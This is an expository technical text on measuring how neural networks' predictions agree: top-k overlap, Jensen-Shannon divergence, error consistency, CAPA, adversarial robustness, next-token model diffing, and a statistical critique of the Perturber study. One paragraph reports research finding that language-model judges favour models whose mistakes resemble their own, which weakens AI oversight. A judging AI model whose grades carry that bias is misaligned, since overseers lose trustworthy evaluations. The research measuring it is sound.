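The networks' accuracies set a minimum and a maximum for their agreement. If the accuracies are a and b, the networks disagree on at least a fraction |a − b| of the images, because one is right and the other wrong there. They agree on at least a fraction a + b − 1, because both are right on at least that many. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 therefore allow an agreement between 0.5 and 0.9.

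Top-k overlap takes more of the list into account by counting the classes that appear in both top-k lists and dividing by k. The table compares two illustrative top-5 lists for the same picture of a dog.

| Place | Network A | Network B | Classes shared so far | Overlap at this depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | husky | white wolf | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | malamute | husky | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | white wolf | Samoyed | 2 | 2/3 |
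| 4 | Samoyed | Arctic fox | 3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | Eskimo dog | kuvasz | 3 | 3/5 |

The networks disagree on the top class but share three of their top five classes, so the top-5 overlap is 3/5. If each network could detect only that the picture showed a dog and picked five of the 90 breeds at random, the lists would share 0.28 classes on average.

Some researchers prefer the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared classes by the number of distinct classes across both lists. Here the lists share three classes and contain seven distinct ones, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. For lists of equal length, the Jaccard index is o/(2 − o), where o is the overlap. The two measures therefore rank any set of comparisons in the same order, and reporting both adds no information.

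Overlap ignores order within the list. Two networks with the same five classes in reverse order would score 1. A rank-weighted measure gives more credit for agreement near the top, and the simplest one is average overlap, which is the mean of the overlaps at every depth from 1 to k. In the table, that is

(0 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 3/5) / 5 ≈ 0.50

A class that both networks rank first counts at all five depths and contributes 0.46 to the average, while a class that both rank fifth counts only at the last depth and contributes 0.04.

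Average overlap still ignores the probabilities behind the ranks, and like plain overlap it gives no credit for related classes. Network A's malamute and Eskimo dog are sled dogs, like the husky that both networks list, but they count as complete misses. The score also depends on k. The same two lists would have an overlap of 3/4 if the display showed only four places.

Like CKA, all of these measures can also compare each network with itself before and after a perturbation, which shows whose predictions changed more.

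### Comparing probabilities, and the problem of scale

Ranks don't show how far apart the class probabilities are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two-class examples. Two networks with outputs of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) have different top classes, even though their probabilities are almost the same. If the outputs are instead (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), the top class is the same, but the first network gives it nearly all the probability and the second splits the probability almost evenly.

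Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between whole distributions. For one input, let p and q be the two networks' probabilities and m their average, class by class. Then

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(c) log₂( p(c) / m(c) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. It becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a class to which the first gives a positive probability. Comparing each network with the average avoids this, and JSD always lies between 0 and 1 when the logarithm has base 2. The first of the two pairs above has a JSD of 0.0003. The second pair, which has the same top class, has a JSD of 0.27, about 900 times as large.

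JSD doesn't depend on which answer is correct or how the classes are related. If A is certain of "husky", the JSD is 1 whether B is certain of "malamute" or of "teapot". JSD also gives little weight to unlikely classes. If a perturbation raises a class's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the class's logit rises by 4.6 relative to the leading classes, but JSD barely changes.

Another difficulty is that JSD depends on the scale of the logits as well as their order. Suppose two networks give three classes logits of (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0). They rank the classes identically, so their agreement and overlap are perfect at every depth. But their top probabilities after the softmax are 0.87 and 0.67, and the JSD between their predictions is 0.05. Different training recipes can easily cause such a difference in scale, since a longer run or a different objective may make one network more confident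 without changing many of its choices.

The scale of the logits also affects how strongly a network seems to respond to a perturbation. If the top logit falls by 1 in both networks, the first network's logits become (3, 2, 0) and its top probability drops from 0.87 to 0.71. The second network's logits become (1, 1, 0), so its two leading classes are tied, and its top probability drops further, from 0.67 to 0.42. At high confidence, even a large change in the logits can barely change the probabilities. If only two classes have non-negligible probability and the lead shrinks from 10 logits to 6, the top probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.998, so a display of probabilities hides the change.

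Raw logits can't be compared directly between networks, because adding the same number to all of a network's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. A logit of 12 in A and 9 in B doesn't show which network is more confident. The added number cancels in differences between logits within one network, but these differences still depend on the logits' scale. To correct for scale, one can divide the differences by the standard deviation of that network's logits, or multiply each network's logits by a constant chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary images. If a difference between the networks disappears after this rescaling, it was mainly a difference in confidence.

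### Being right and wrong on the same images

Two accurate networks agree on many images merely because both are usually right. Error consistency removes this part. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters. It considers only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the networks have accuracies p_A and p_B and their errors are independent, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

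c_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

Error consistency compares the observed share, c_obs, with this expectation:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means as much overlap as chance would produce, and a negative κ means less. Suppose A classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and B classifies 70 correctly, with their results overlapping as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 65 | 15 |
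| A wrong | 5 | 15 |

The expected overlap is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The observed overlap is (65 + 15)/100 = 0.80, so κ is 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47. Because the accuracies differ, the networks can match on at most 90 of the 100 images, so κ can't exceed 0.74 here.

The 15 images that both networks misclassify count as overlap even if the networks choose different wrong classes, so agreement on the top class could be anything from 65% to 80% with the same κ. Error consistency also ignores confidence and, unlike agreement and JSD, needs correct labels.

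Small samples make κ noisy. With 160 images and accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, two networks with independent errors would get a κ within about 0.15 of zero 95% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues estimate such ranges by simulation because Cohen's original confidence interval, which many publications still use, is wrong. Very high accuracy is also a problem. On ordinary ImageNet images sorted into the 16 categories, people and networks were right about 96% of the time. The overlap expected by chance is then 0.92, so κ depends on the few remaining images.

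Perturbed images are useful here because they lower accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues used silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three, the errors of 16 standard CNNs trained on ImageNet were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this, since the networks' accuracy on silhouettes averaged 0.54 and people's averaged 0.75. A high κ between two such networks is therefore normal and doesn't show that they have anything special in common.

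Some of this consistency may come from the images. If a picture is blurred beyond recognition or has the wrong label, most networks will get it wrong, however they work. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. They compare this to two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps.

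Goel and colleagues developed a similar measure for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Its observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p_A(o) p_B(o)

The sum runs over the options o of a question. For the expected agreement, they imagine two independent models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

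c_exp = p̄_A p̄_B + (1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B) · average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p̄ is the average probability that a model assigns to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The final score uses the same formula as κ. If the data include only the chosen options, each can be assigned a probability of 1.

Unlike error consistency, CAPA depends on whether two models make the same mistake or different ones. If the 100 images in the table were questions with four options, the expected agreement would be 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. CAPA would be 0.52 if the models chose the same wrong option on all 15 questions that both got wrong, and 0.17 if they chose different ones on all 15. Error consistency would be 0.47 in both cases.

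CAPA can give a score of 0 to two identical models when they are unsure. If a model gives 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question, comparing it with an exact copy gives observed and expected agreement of 0.52 each. CAPA is therefore 0, even though the JSD is also 0 because the probabilities are identical. CAPA measures whether the models tend to favor the same answers more on some questions than on others, which is not exactly whether their distributions match.

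Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models that grade other models' answers. They compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 questions and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after they controlled for the graded model's accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). They also report that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which would make it harder for one model to catch another's errors.

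### Do robust networks make the same predictions?

Different measures can support opposite conclusions about the same networks. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), Jones, Springer and colleagues argued that adversarial training constrains networks so strongly that robust ones learn similar representations whatever their architecture, initial weights or training settings. Their experiments used ImageNet and mostly compared representations, with CKA as a main measure.

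In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde and colleagues tested whether this similarity extends to predictions. Their ImageNet networks came from seven CNN architectures: four ResNets or wide ResNets, a ResNeXt, a DenseNet and a VGG. The networks were either standard (ε = 0) or trained against L2 attacks of strength ε = 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 3, though a few combinations of architecture and strength were missing. They paired only networks trained on the same dataset at the same strength, which gives 21 pairs each at ε = 0 and ε = 3. For each pair, they calculated agreement and JSD on the same images.

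On ordinary images, agreement fell as robustness rose. The JSD scores also varied more from pair to pair instead of converging. The most robust networks agreed much less often than their accuracies would have allowed. If robust networks were nearly interchangeable, their predictions should have matched more closely.

The fall in agreement is harder to interpret, because the networks also became less accurate. The seven networks' average accuracy was 75.6% at ε = 0 and 63.0% at ε = 3. With independent errors, two networks would agree on about 57% of images at ε = 0 and 40% at ε = 3, because both would be right less often. Klabunde and colleagues show that differences in accuracy did not force agreement down, since the highest possible agreement remained well above what they observed. They also note that agreement rose relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, but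 they don't put much weight on this, because the lowest value assumes an unlikely pattern of errors. Error consistency or CAPA would be a better test of whether robust networks agree less than expected for their accuracy. The JSD results have a similar limitation, because networks that differ in confidence can have a high JSD even when they rank the classes alike.

The result was the opposite on inverted images, which a researcher builds to give one network nearly the same representation as a target photograph. Both agreement and similarity by JSD rose with robustness, for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10. Klabunde and colleagues started each inversion from a photograph of a different class than the target. For a standard network, the inverted image looked almost exactly like the starting photograph, so it gave a second network little evidence of the target. For a robust network, the image contained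 visible parts of the target. When the target was a fish, for example, the image included its fins and texture but not the dark background. A second robust network could often use the same parts.

Nanda and colleagues found a similar trend in representations when they trained two ResNets and two VGGs on CIFAR-10 with two seeds each. Adversarial training made the invariances of the different architectures more alike. Robust networks therefore seem to rely on more of the same features, even though they don't choose the same class on ordinary photographs.

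Klabunde and colleagues then tested whether the disagreement came from differences in the networks' representations. If it did, the representations should be less similar on the images where predictions differed. For the most robust ImageNet networks, however, three of the four representation measures gave higher similarity on those images. The fourth, nearest-neighbor overlap, was lower by less than one neighbor out of ten. The remaining candidate was the final classification layer, which turns the last representation into logits.

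To test this, they replaced the final layer of each network trained at ε = 3 with a new one that had random weights, and trained only this layer for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) on ordinary ImageNet images. The networks then agreed more often than before, and more often than the standard networks, even though they had lost some accuracy and robustness, which would normally reduce agreement. Pairs that included the ResNet-18 were the exception, because its new layer performed poorly.

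The experiment shows that robust representations are similar enough to support more consistent predictions. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original final layers disagreed because the representations became similar only late in training, leaving those layers too little time to adjust. But the new layers were trained on ordinary images, while the original networks were trained on attacked ones, which could also explain the improvement. Training new final layers on attacked images would separate these explanations. Retraining the final layers of the standard networks in the same way would show whether the gain depends on robustness.

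Some of the disagreement may also be between closely related classes, such as huskies and malamutes, which two networks can separate differently even when their CKA is high. Merging the dog breeds before calculating agreement would show how much of the disagreement is of this kind.

### Comparing the next token

A language model predicts a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position of a text. To compare two models, we give both the same text up to some point and take the k most likely next tokens from each. Agreement, overlap and JSD then apply as they do to image classes. A 300-token text yields almost 300 comparisons. The perturbation can be a changed word or an added instruction.

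The method requires both models to receive exactly the same preceding text. Otherwise, the comparison mixes differences between the models with differences between their inputs. The models must also split text into tokens the same way, which Llama and Qwen, for example, do not. If they split it differently, an overlap score can count a mismatch even when both models are about to write the same thing.

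An early tool for this purpose was LMdiff. According to *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (2022), it compared the probability distributions of two language models and suggested texts worth inspecting. Choosing the texts is a problem in itself, because a benchmark contains only what its designers thought of. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, let the models supply the texts instead. Their method samples token sequences that model A considers fairly likely and calculates the difference in negative log-likelihood, a measure of how unlikely a model considers a text:

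D = NLL_A − NLL_B

It then does the same for sequences that are likely under B. For example, "i=i+1" is likely under a model trained on computer code, because it is a common instruction, but unlikely under a model trained on mathematics, because it is false as an equation. D is then strongly negative. Counting how many sequences fall at each value of D shows how often and how far the models differ. Because D is a single number for a whole sequence, it can identify the texts on which two models differ, but not where in the text the difference arises.

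*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool for reading two models' answers side by side, with the token probabilities visible. Tokens that a model chose with less than about 70% probability have a colored background, and clicking on one shows the alternatives. Berry asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o about an essay by Italo Calvino. These were the candidates for the 26th token of each answer.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
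|---|---|---|
| 1 | the (15.1%) | and (49.3%) |
| 2 | through (13.9%) | full stop (37.2%) |
| 3 | in (12.8%) | as (8.2%) |
| 4 | concerning (11.8%) | comma (4.7%) |
| 5 | themes (11.8%) | during (0.4%) |
| All others | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The top-5 overlap is zero, but the models had already written different texts by this point, so this doesn't show that they disagree about what should come next. Gemini was describing the essay's themes, while GPT-4o was still explaining where Calvino gave the original lecture. Berry acknowledges that the 26th token falls at a different point in each answer and that the models divide text into tokens differently. The tool found different tokens at 281 positions, nearly all the positions that both answers reached. One would expect this once two texts have diverged, even if they express the same ideas.

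The output also depends on chance, because the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Gemini wrote "concerning" although three other candidates were more likely. In a separate test, five answers from Gemini to the same prompt had an average word overlap of 42.4% with one another, while an answer from Gemini and one from GPT-4o had an overlap of 37.1%. If the tool calculates both figures in the same way, changing the model made only slightly more difference than running the same model again.

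The example also shows how a short list can understate uncertainty. LLMbench reports an entropy of 2.315 bits for Gemini at this position. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, and five equally likely options would have 2.32 bits. Rescaling the five listed candidates to add up to 100% gives exactly the reported figure, but leaves out the 34.7% that belongs to other tokens. Each of those must be less likely than the ones listed, so the full entropy is at least about 3 bits. The omission makes almost no difference for GPT-4o, whose list covers nearly everything, so the real gap between the models' uncertainty is larger than the displayed one.

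Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that keeps the preceding text identical. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview. One model first answered prompts from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then fed each answer to both models and scored every position:

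score = KL / (H_A + H_B)

KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions, approximated from the 20 most likely tokens, and H is each model's entropy. Dividing by the entropies gives higher scores to positions where both models are confident but disagree than to positions where both are unsure. At the highest-scoring positions, each model generated 20 continuations of the text, and another language model described the differences.

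Most of the differences were in formatting. At one position in a mathematical answer, all 20 continuations from the preview began the formula with two dollar signs, which put it on its own line, while all 20 from the stable version used one. At another position, the preview always wrote a heading and the stable version always used bold text. The disagreements the method found were real, but they gave little information about how the models' answers differed in substance.

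The score probably contributes to this. If one model gives 0.99 to a double dollar sign and 0.01 to a single one, and the other does the reverse, the score is about 40. If the models assign probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to three ways of continuing an argument, the score is only 0.13, though this difference may matter far more to a reader. A difference in content can also be spread over many tokens, without the models differing strongly at any one position.

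The choice of models may also have mattered, because these two versions differed a good deal in formatting. For example, 0.7% of the stable version's answers contained a table, compared with 13.9% of the preview's. Kempf and colleagues also compared complete answers, using a language model to summarize recurring differences. They found that the stable version tended to use continuous narrative, which is a broader description than the token method produced.

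Researchers can also miss the effect of fine-tuning when they read complete answers. Kempf and colleagues used this method on a version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, and they did not find the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to bringing it out, and even on those, the fine-tuned model's answers did not show it significantly more often than the original model's.

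## A worked comparison of a standard and an adversarially trained network

Sietzen and colleagues let five researchers experiment with Perturber, then took measurements on a different pair of networks to test two of the researchers' visual observations. They describe both stages in enough detail for readers to judge how well the tests support those observations.

### The networks and the participants

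The adversarial fine-tuning ran for roughly 50,000 steps with batches of 128 images, a total of 6.4 million images, or about five passes through ImageNet's training set. Sietzen and colleagues stopped at a top-5 training error of around 0.5, which means the network's top five predictions missed the correct class for about half of the training images. In adversarial training, this error is normally measured on attacked images, so the error on ordinary photographs was probably lower. Even so, the network was often wrong or unsure, and almost any change to an image may alter such a network's predictions.

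The participants were four doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, all working on the interpretability or robustness of neural networks. Four of the five had individual video sessions of about an hour, and the fifth worked alone and sent a written report. In the video sessions, participants used the tool freely while thinking aloud. Before each action, the researchers asked them to say what they intended to do and to give any hypothesis they had about how the network would respond. This was a good precaution because the results could then contradict a stated expectation, as they did with the one about blur.

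Two of the five participants had helped to design Perturber and were co-authors of the paper. A third joined the design work after the session and also became a co-author. Sietzen and colleagues disclose this and note that it is common in such studies. Their involvement does little harm when the aim is to collect hypotheses, but it makes agreement among the participants weaker evidence for those hypotheses. All five also looked at the same networks and the same few objects, so when three people noticed the same weakness, their observations all came from one network.

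### What the participants saw

Three participants were surprised by how vulnerable the adversarially trained model seemed to geometric changes, such as zooming or rotating. Two found it very sensitive to the background. One expert showed that tilting the dog and placing it on a street was enough to disturb the model. Geometric changes also affected the standard model. In one demonstration, its predictions sometimes changed rapidly as the user moved the dog across the picture.

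In the published example for backgrounds, a race car, blurring the background had little influence on the standard model's predictions, whereas the adversarially trained model gave "racer" a probability of 11% on grass and 7% on a uniform green background. The odds of "racer" against all other classes fell from 0.124 to 0.075, a drop of 0.5 in log-odds. If the standard model had started at 99%, the same drop would have taken it only to 98.4%, a change that is easy to miss. Grabinski found in a doctoral thesis that adversarially robust models are significantly less overconfident than standard ones, so showing probabilities can make them look more sensitive than they are.

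The participants relied mainly on the predictions and got most of their insights from watching them change. Sietzen and colleagues infer that live perturbation could also be useful for models whose neurons are inaccessible. They still consider activations essential for seeing which image features influence a decision, but they base this on their own exploration of texture and shape. Neither follow-up test measured neuron activations. The study therefore supports perturbing inputs and watching predictions more strongly than the paired activation view.

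### The Background Challenge

For the follow-up tests, Sietzen and colleagues switched to ResNet-50, using a standard model from the PyTorch library and an adversarially trained one from a library of robust models. This was sensible because a weakness that came only from Inception-V1 or from their own short fine-tuning would probably not reappear in these networks.

They tested the observation about backgrounds with the Background Challenge from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). Xiao and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images per class. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The challenge uses backgrounds chosen to make the network misclassify the object. In one of their experiments, a single insect background made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of the non-insect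 objects as insects.

The standard model scored 22.3% and the adversarially trained model 12.3%. If the test used all 4,050 objects, the standard error of the difference is less than one percentage point, so the choice of test images can't explain the ten-point gap.

Sietzen and colleagues give the score for random guessing as 11.1%, which would put the adversarially trained model, at 12.3%, barely above chance. That baseline is right when each object appears in one picture, but Xiao and colleagues count an object as susceptible if even one background makes the network predict that background's class. If a network must withstand every background to be scored correct on an object, independent random guesses would be right on two pictures of the same object only 1.2% of the time, and on a hundred pictures almost never. A network that always predicted "dog" would still score 11.1%. The 12.3%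 could therefore reflect either a fixed tendency to predict one class or a modest but real ability to recognize objects. Separate scores for the nine classes would show which explanation is correct.

Being misled by backgrounds is also different from relying on them. Xiao and colleagues measured both in standard networks, and the table gives their results for three networks trained on ImageNet.

| | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-b0 | ResNet-50 |
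|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 67.9% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 69.7% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 56.1% | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| Difference between these two | 13.6 | 11.9 | 6.0 |
| Background only, object removed | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

Of the three networks, ResNet-50 predicts the class from the background alone most accurately and is least affected by a wrong background. The Background Challenge measures only the effect of a wrong background. Sietzen and colleagues accordingly conclude that the adversarially trained network is "considerably more susceptible to adversarial backgrounds".

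The table also includes a control for cutting and pasting, which the Background Challenge score lacks. ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the unedited nine-class pictures correctly, but only 82.3% when the object was pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class. Most of that 14-point drop probably comes from the cutting and pasting. Accuracy fell only another 6 points when the background came from a random class. A network that classifies cut-out objects poorly would do badly in the Background Challenge even if misleading backgrounds had no effect on it. Subtracting the accuracy on random-class backgrounds from the accuracy on same-class backgrounds removes most of this effect, so the difference in the fourth row is a better measure for comparing two networks.

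### Which adversarially trained network was it?

Interpreting the ten-point gap requires knowing how accurate the two networks were on ordinary photographs, which depends on the strength of the attacks used to train the second one. Sietzen and colleagues describe these as L2 attacks with ε = 3/255, probably a misprint for 3.0. The library they used is documented in *Robustness (Python Library)* by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019). Its ImageNet table lists an L2 model with ε = 3.0 and uses fractions of 255 only for the L∞ models, at 4/255 and 8/255.

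An L2 strength of 3/255, or about 0.012, is possible. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a separate release from the research group behind the library, includes an L2 network trained at 0.01. But the two readings, 3 and 3/255, differ by a factor of 255. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 change of 3 moves each color value by about two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, while a change of 3/255 moves it by less than a hundredth of a step. A network trained against such a weak attack would probably be almost as accurate as the standard one, so a large gap in the Background Challenge would be much more surprising.

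If the adversarially trained network was the one with ε = 3.0, its accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet photographs is 57.90%, compared with 76.13% for the standard ResNet-50. But under an L2 attack of strength 3, its accuracy is about 35%, compared with 0.13% for the standard network.

### How much of the gap is lower accuracy?

The adversarially trained network was therefore already 18 points behind on images with their original backgrounds. If Background Challenge scores fall in proportion to ordinary accuracy, it should score 22.3 × 57.90/76.13, or about 17.0%. Lower ordinary accuracy would then explain 5.3 points of the ten-point gap, leaving 4.7 points to be explained by a particular weakness to changed backgrounds.

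This correction may be too large, because the accuracies were measured on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the challenge has nine. Telling a dog from an insect is easier than telling a husky from a malamute, so networks differ less in accuracy on broad classes. For example, MobileNetV3 and ResNet-50 are 9.7 percentage points apart on ImageNet but 5.2 points apart on Xiao and colleagues' unedited nine-class pictures.

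It may also be too small, because less accurate networks can lose a larger share of their accuracy when backgrounds change. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek, 2025) reports results for two standard networks whose accuracies are very close to those of the two ResNet-50s. Substituting real backgrounds reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 58.1% to 32.7% and VGG 19's from 76.3% to 60.2%. The gap between them grew from 18 percentage points to more than 27, although neither had adversarial training. Multiplying the standard ResNet-50's 22.3% by the ratio of the two reduced accuracies, 32.7/60.2, gives 12.1%, almost exactly the adversarially trained network's score.

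The close match is partly luck, since the tests differ and AlexNet is a much older and simpler design, but it shows that lower accuracy could account for the whole gap. Factors other than accuracy also matter. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 are within half a point of each other on ImageNet, yet a misleading background lowers EfficientNet-b0's accuracy by twice as much. A difference of this size between one standard network and one adversarially trained network is therefore not unusual enough to be attributed to adversarial training.

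A direct control would be a standard ResNet-50 stopped early in training, at about 58% accuracy. If it also scored around 12% in the Background Challenge, the adversarially trained network would no longer appear to have a special weakness. A score closer to 20% would make Sietzen and colleagues' conclusion much stronger, though a partly trained network may have peculiarities of its own.

### The rotation test

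To test the observation about geometric changes, Sietzen and colleagues rendered Perturber's four objects. They used seven camera angles around each object (yaw), from −70° to 70°, at two heights and two distances, which gives 28 views per object. For each combination of height and distance, they chose the view at −23.3° as the prototype, so each object had four prototypes. They then measured how far the network's predictions moved from those for the prototype as the camera turned.

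Their fluctuation score for one prototype is

f = Σᵥ ‖ℓ* − ℓᵥ‖ / s

The vector ℓ* contains the ten highest logits in the prototype view. The vector ℓᵥ contains the logits of the same ten classes in view v, even if other classes have higher logits there. The bars denote the L2 distance between the two vectors. The sum runs over the camera angles, and s is the standard deviation of the logits of all 1,000 classes in the prototype view.

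With three classes instead of ten, suppose the logits are 9, 7 and 6 in the prototype view and 6, 7 and 4 in a turned view. The differences are 3, 0 and 2, so the distance between the two sets of logits is √13, or about 3.6. If s is 2, the turned view adds 1.8 to the score. Six turned views that each moved the logits this far would give a score of 10.8.

The score doesn't use correct labels, so a network that misclassifies the race car as a toaster from every angle, with unchanged logits, gets a perfect score of zero. "Fluctuates more" therefore means that the predictions are less stable, not necessarily less accurate.

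Dividing by s corrects for the scale of the logits, which probably differs between the two networks. Doubling all of a network's logits would double both the distances and s, leaving the score unchanged.

Even after division by s, the two networks' scores are not fully comparable. Most of the 1,000 classes have nothing to do with the object, yet they largely determine s. Suppose the top ten logits move by a distance of 10 in both networks, but s is 2.5 in the standard network and 2 in the adversarially trained one. The turn then adds 4 to the standard network's score and 5 to the adversarially trained network's score. Also, s is computed from the prototype view alone, so a network that hardly recognizes the object in that view may have flat logits there, and thus a small s and a high score. Publishing the distances and the standard deviations separately would show whether the adversarially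 trained network's predictions moved more.

The score also depends on changes that don't affect the predictions. If a turn lowers every logit by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the distance over ten classes is √10, or about 3.2. Subtracting each view's average logit from its logits would remove this effect, though it may rarely matter in practice.

The adversarially trained network had considerably higher scores on three of the four objects. Sietzen and colleagues conclude that such a network "can be indeed more vulnerable to rotations of the main object". The cautious "can" is appropriate because, if each object were equally likely to favor either network, at least three of the four would favor the standard network 31% of the time. The size of the differences makes chance less likely than this figure suggests, but multiple prototypes of the same object are not independent cases.

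The rotation test also used the objects that came with Perturber, which had been available to the participants. Both tests used new networks, but only the Background Challenge used new photographs. Its result is therefore further removed from the original impression, which makes it the better replication despite the doubts about accuracy. The rotation test also covered only part of what the participants reported. They had zoomed and tilted the objects too, and the test did not measure tilting or the effect of zooming.

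### Searching for a striking case

One participant described the exploration as trying to answer "How can I break a model?" That is a good way to find weaknesses, but the cases found this way are unrepresentative. Perturber has more than 20 controls, and a user can combine them. Suppose each of 20 controls, tried separately, has a 5% chance of producing a difference that looks striking but is only a quirk of the scene. The chance of finding at least one such difference is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Trying several objects and moving each slider through its whole range raises that chance further.

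If participants spend more time trying to break the adversarially trained model, perhaps because a failure is more interesting in a model known for robustness, they will find more of its weaknesses even if both models have equally many. The two observations that Sietzen and colleagues chose to test both concerned weaknesses of the adversarially trained model. They did not report a similar test of the standard model's unstable predictions when the dog moved across the picture. The two confirmed observations therefore can't show which network copes better with geometric changes in general.

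Researchers can also select which neurons to show. A ready-made group in Perturber can contain about 70 neurons, while a published figure often shows one or two. Even if the differences in response between the two networks were only random variation, the largest of 70 would typically lie about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Sietzen and colleagues describe the neuron in their patch-shuffling example as hand-picked, so it illustrates what a neuron can do but is weak evidence of how the whole layer responds.

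A systematic search can replace choosing neurons by eye. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool built around the vulnerability of individual neurons to attacks. Ranking neurons by a measure is still selection, so the images used to choose neurons should again be different from those used to report their responses.

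### From exploration to a test

A better version of the study would also begin with a user moving sliders and looking for surprises. This exploration doesn't need to be fair or representative, but it helps to log everything tried, including the perturbations that made no difference, so readers can see how long the search was.

The next step is to write down a hypothesis precise enough to be proven wrong. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 might lose more accuracy than a standard network of equal accuracy when objects move from backgrounds of their own class to backgrounds of a random class. "The adversarially trained model is sensitive to backgrounds" is too vague, because every network is sensitive to them to some extent.

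The researcher should choose the measure, and the smallest difference that would count as support, before seeing any results. For backgrounds, the measure could be the difference between the two pasted conditions. For rotation, it could be the share of views in which the top class changes, after merging closely related classes, with the fluctuation score as a second measure. Choosing between these measures after seeing the results would have the same problem as choosing slider settings that give a striking case.

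The test then needs inputs that were not used in the exploration. Four objects are too few for a general claim about rotation. With 20 new objects, the same proportion as three of four would mean that the adversarially trained network was less stable on 15. Chance would produce a majority at least that large in the direction the hypothesis predicted only about 2% of the time.

The comparison also needs several networks. Besides the L2 model, Engstrom and colleagues' library includes two ResNet-50s trained against L∞ attacks, with accuracies of 62.42% and 47.91% on unperturbed photographs. Each could be paired with a standard network of similar accuracy. If all three adversarially trained networks lost more than their partners, the result would be unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one training run. Repeating the training with different seeds would show how much the result varies when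 nothing else changes.

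## When a difference can be put down to architecture

The two networks in Perturber's dog example share an architecture, so architecture can't explain any difference between them. When two networks have different architectures, people readily attribute differences between them to architecture.

1. The two networks respond differently to the perturbation.
2. They have different architectures.
3. Nothing else that matters differs between them.
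4. The difference would appear again if someone retrained both networks.
5. Therefore, the architecture causes the difference.

Showing that the networks respond differently to perturbation requires results from both networks on both the original and the perturbed images, because a gap on the perturbed images may already exist on the originals. It is usually clear that the architectures differ, but an architecture combines many choices, including the network's size, its activation function and how its first layer divides up the image. The argument can therefore hold for the architecture as a whole without showing which choice is responsible. Most problems with the argument come from the claims that nothing else differs between the networks and that the difference in their responses would recur.

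### Would the difference recur?

Suppose a researcher trains three networks of architecture A and three of architecture B, each from its own seed. Under a perturbation, the A networks lose 12, 15 and 18 points of accuracy and the B networks lose 14, 17 and 20. The table gives the B network's accuracy loss minus the A network's for each pair of one A and one B network.

| | B loses 14 | B loses 17 | B loses 20 |
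|---|---|---|---|
| A loses 12 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| A loses 15 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| A loses 18 | −4 | −1 | 2 |

On average, B loses 2 points more than A. But A loses more in three of the nine pairs, so someone who trained one network of each architecture would have a one in three chance of finding that A loses more. Even with all six networks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.8 to 8.8 points. The researcher would need roughly 36 networks of each architecture to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

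More test images wouldn't solve this, because they only measure the same six networks more precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran into the problem when comparing recipes for fine-tuning a language model. It at first attributed any gap between two single runs to the recipe, as if repeating a run would give the same score. When only the seed changed, scores varied between runs by about twice the error usually quoted, which doesn't cover retraining.

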